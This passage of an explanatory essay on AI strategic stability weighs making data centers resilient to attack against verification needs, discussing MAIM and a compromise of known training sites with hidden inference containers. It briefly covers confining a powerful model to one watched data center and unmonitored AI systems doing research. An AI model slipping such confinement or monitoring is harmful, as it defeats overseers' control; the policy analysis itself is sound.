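A state could make its data centers less useful to attack instead of hiding them. In the earlier rule (B attacks if p × s × L > C), this resilience lowers s, the chance that an attack would stop A's program. The nervous B, which saw a 30% chance of A gaining a decisive advantage, attacks only if s is above one third. If A could keep s below that, B would hold back even if A handed over its whole target list. If B learned that A was far ahead and raised its estimate to 70%, A would have to get s below about 14%, which would be much harder.

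Backups are the cheapest form of resilience, but they save only the work already done. If a strike disabled a data center for 180 days, as in the earlier table, a second site that could take over in 10 days would shorten the delay by about 170 days. Spare capacity on that scale is extremely expensive, though a company could use the second site to serve ordinary customers until it was needed.

Hardening a building against drones is fairly cheap, but building deep underground is very slow. Neither protects against hackers, insiders or tampered parts.

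Resilience can also get in the way of verification. A suspicious rival would see spare chips as a reserve for a secret training run, so an agreement would have to count them and perhaps let inspectors keep them switched off. Inspectors would also have to watch any backup copy of a model kept in another city. Otherwise the copy would defeat the purpose of an approach that Scher and Thiergart like, which is to monitor a powerful model by making sure it never leaves one closely watched data center.

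Hendrycks and his coauthors would object more fundamentally, because MAIM depends on large AI projects staying vulnerable. In their view, a government that made its program impossible to stop would frighten its rivals no matter how much it disclosed. Someone who worries mainly about an attack by mistake would find resilience more appealing.

Harack and colleagues sketch a compromise in which two states agree to develop new models only in large data centers at known locations and run finished models in hidden containers. Each could then threaten the other's future progress, but neither could disarm the other by striking first, because the victim would still have its existing AI. This resembles the Cold War mix of visible silos and hidden submarines.

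The compromise works only if running a finished model can't change the balance of power. That was easier to believe when people did all the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that AI systems running without monitoring could think through research ideas and write the code for experiments. If they become good enough at this, a rival would have to assume that any hidden container might be used for AI research.
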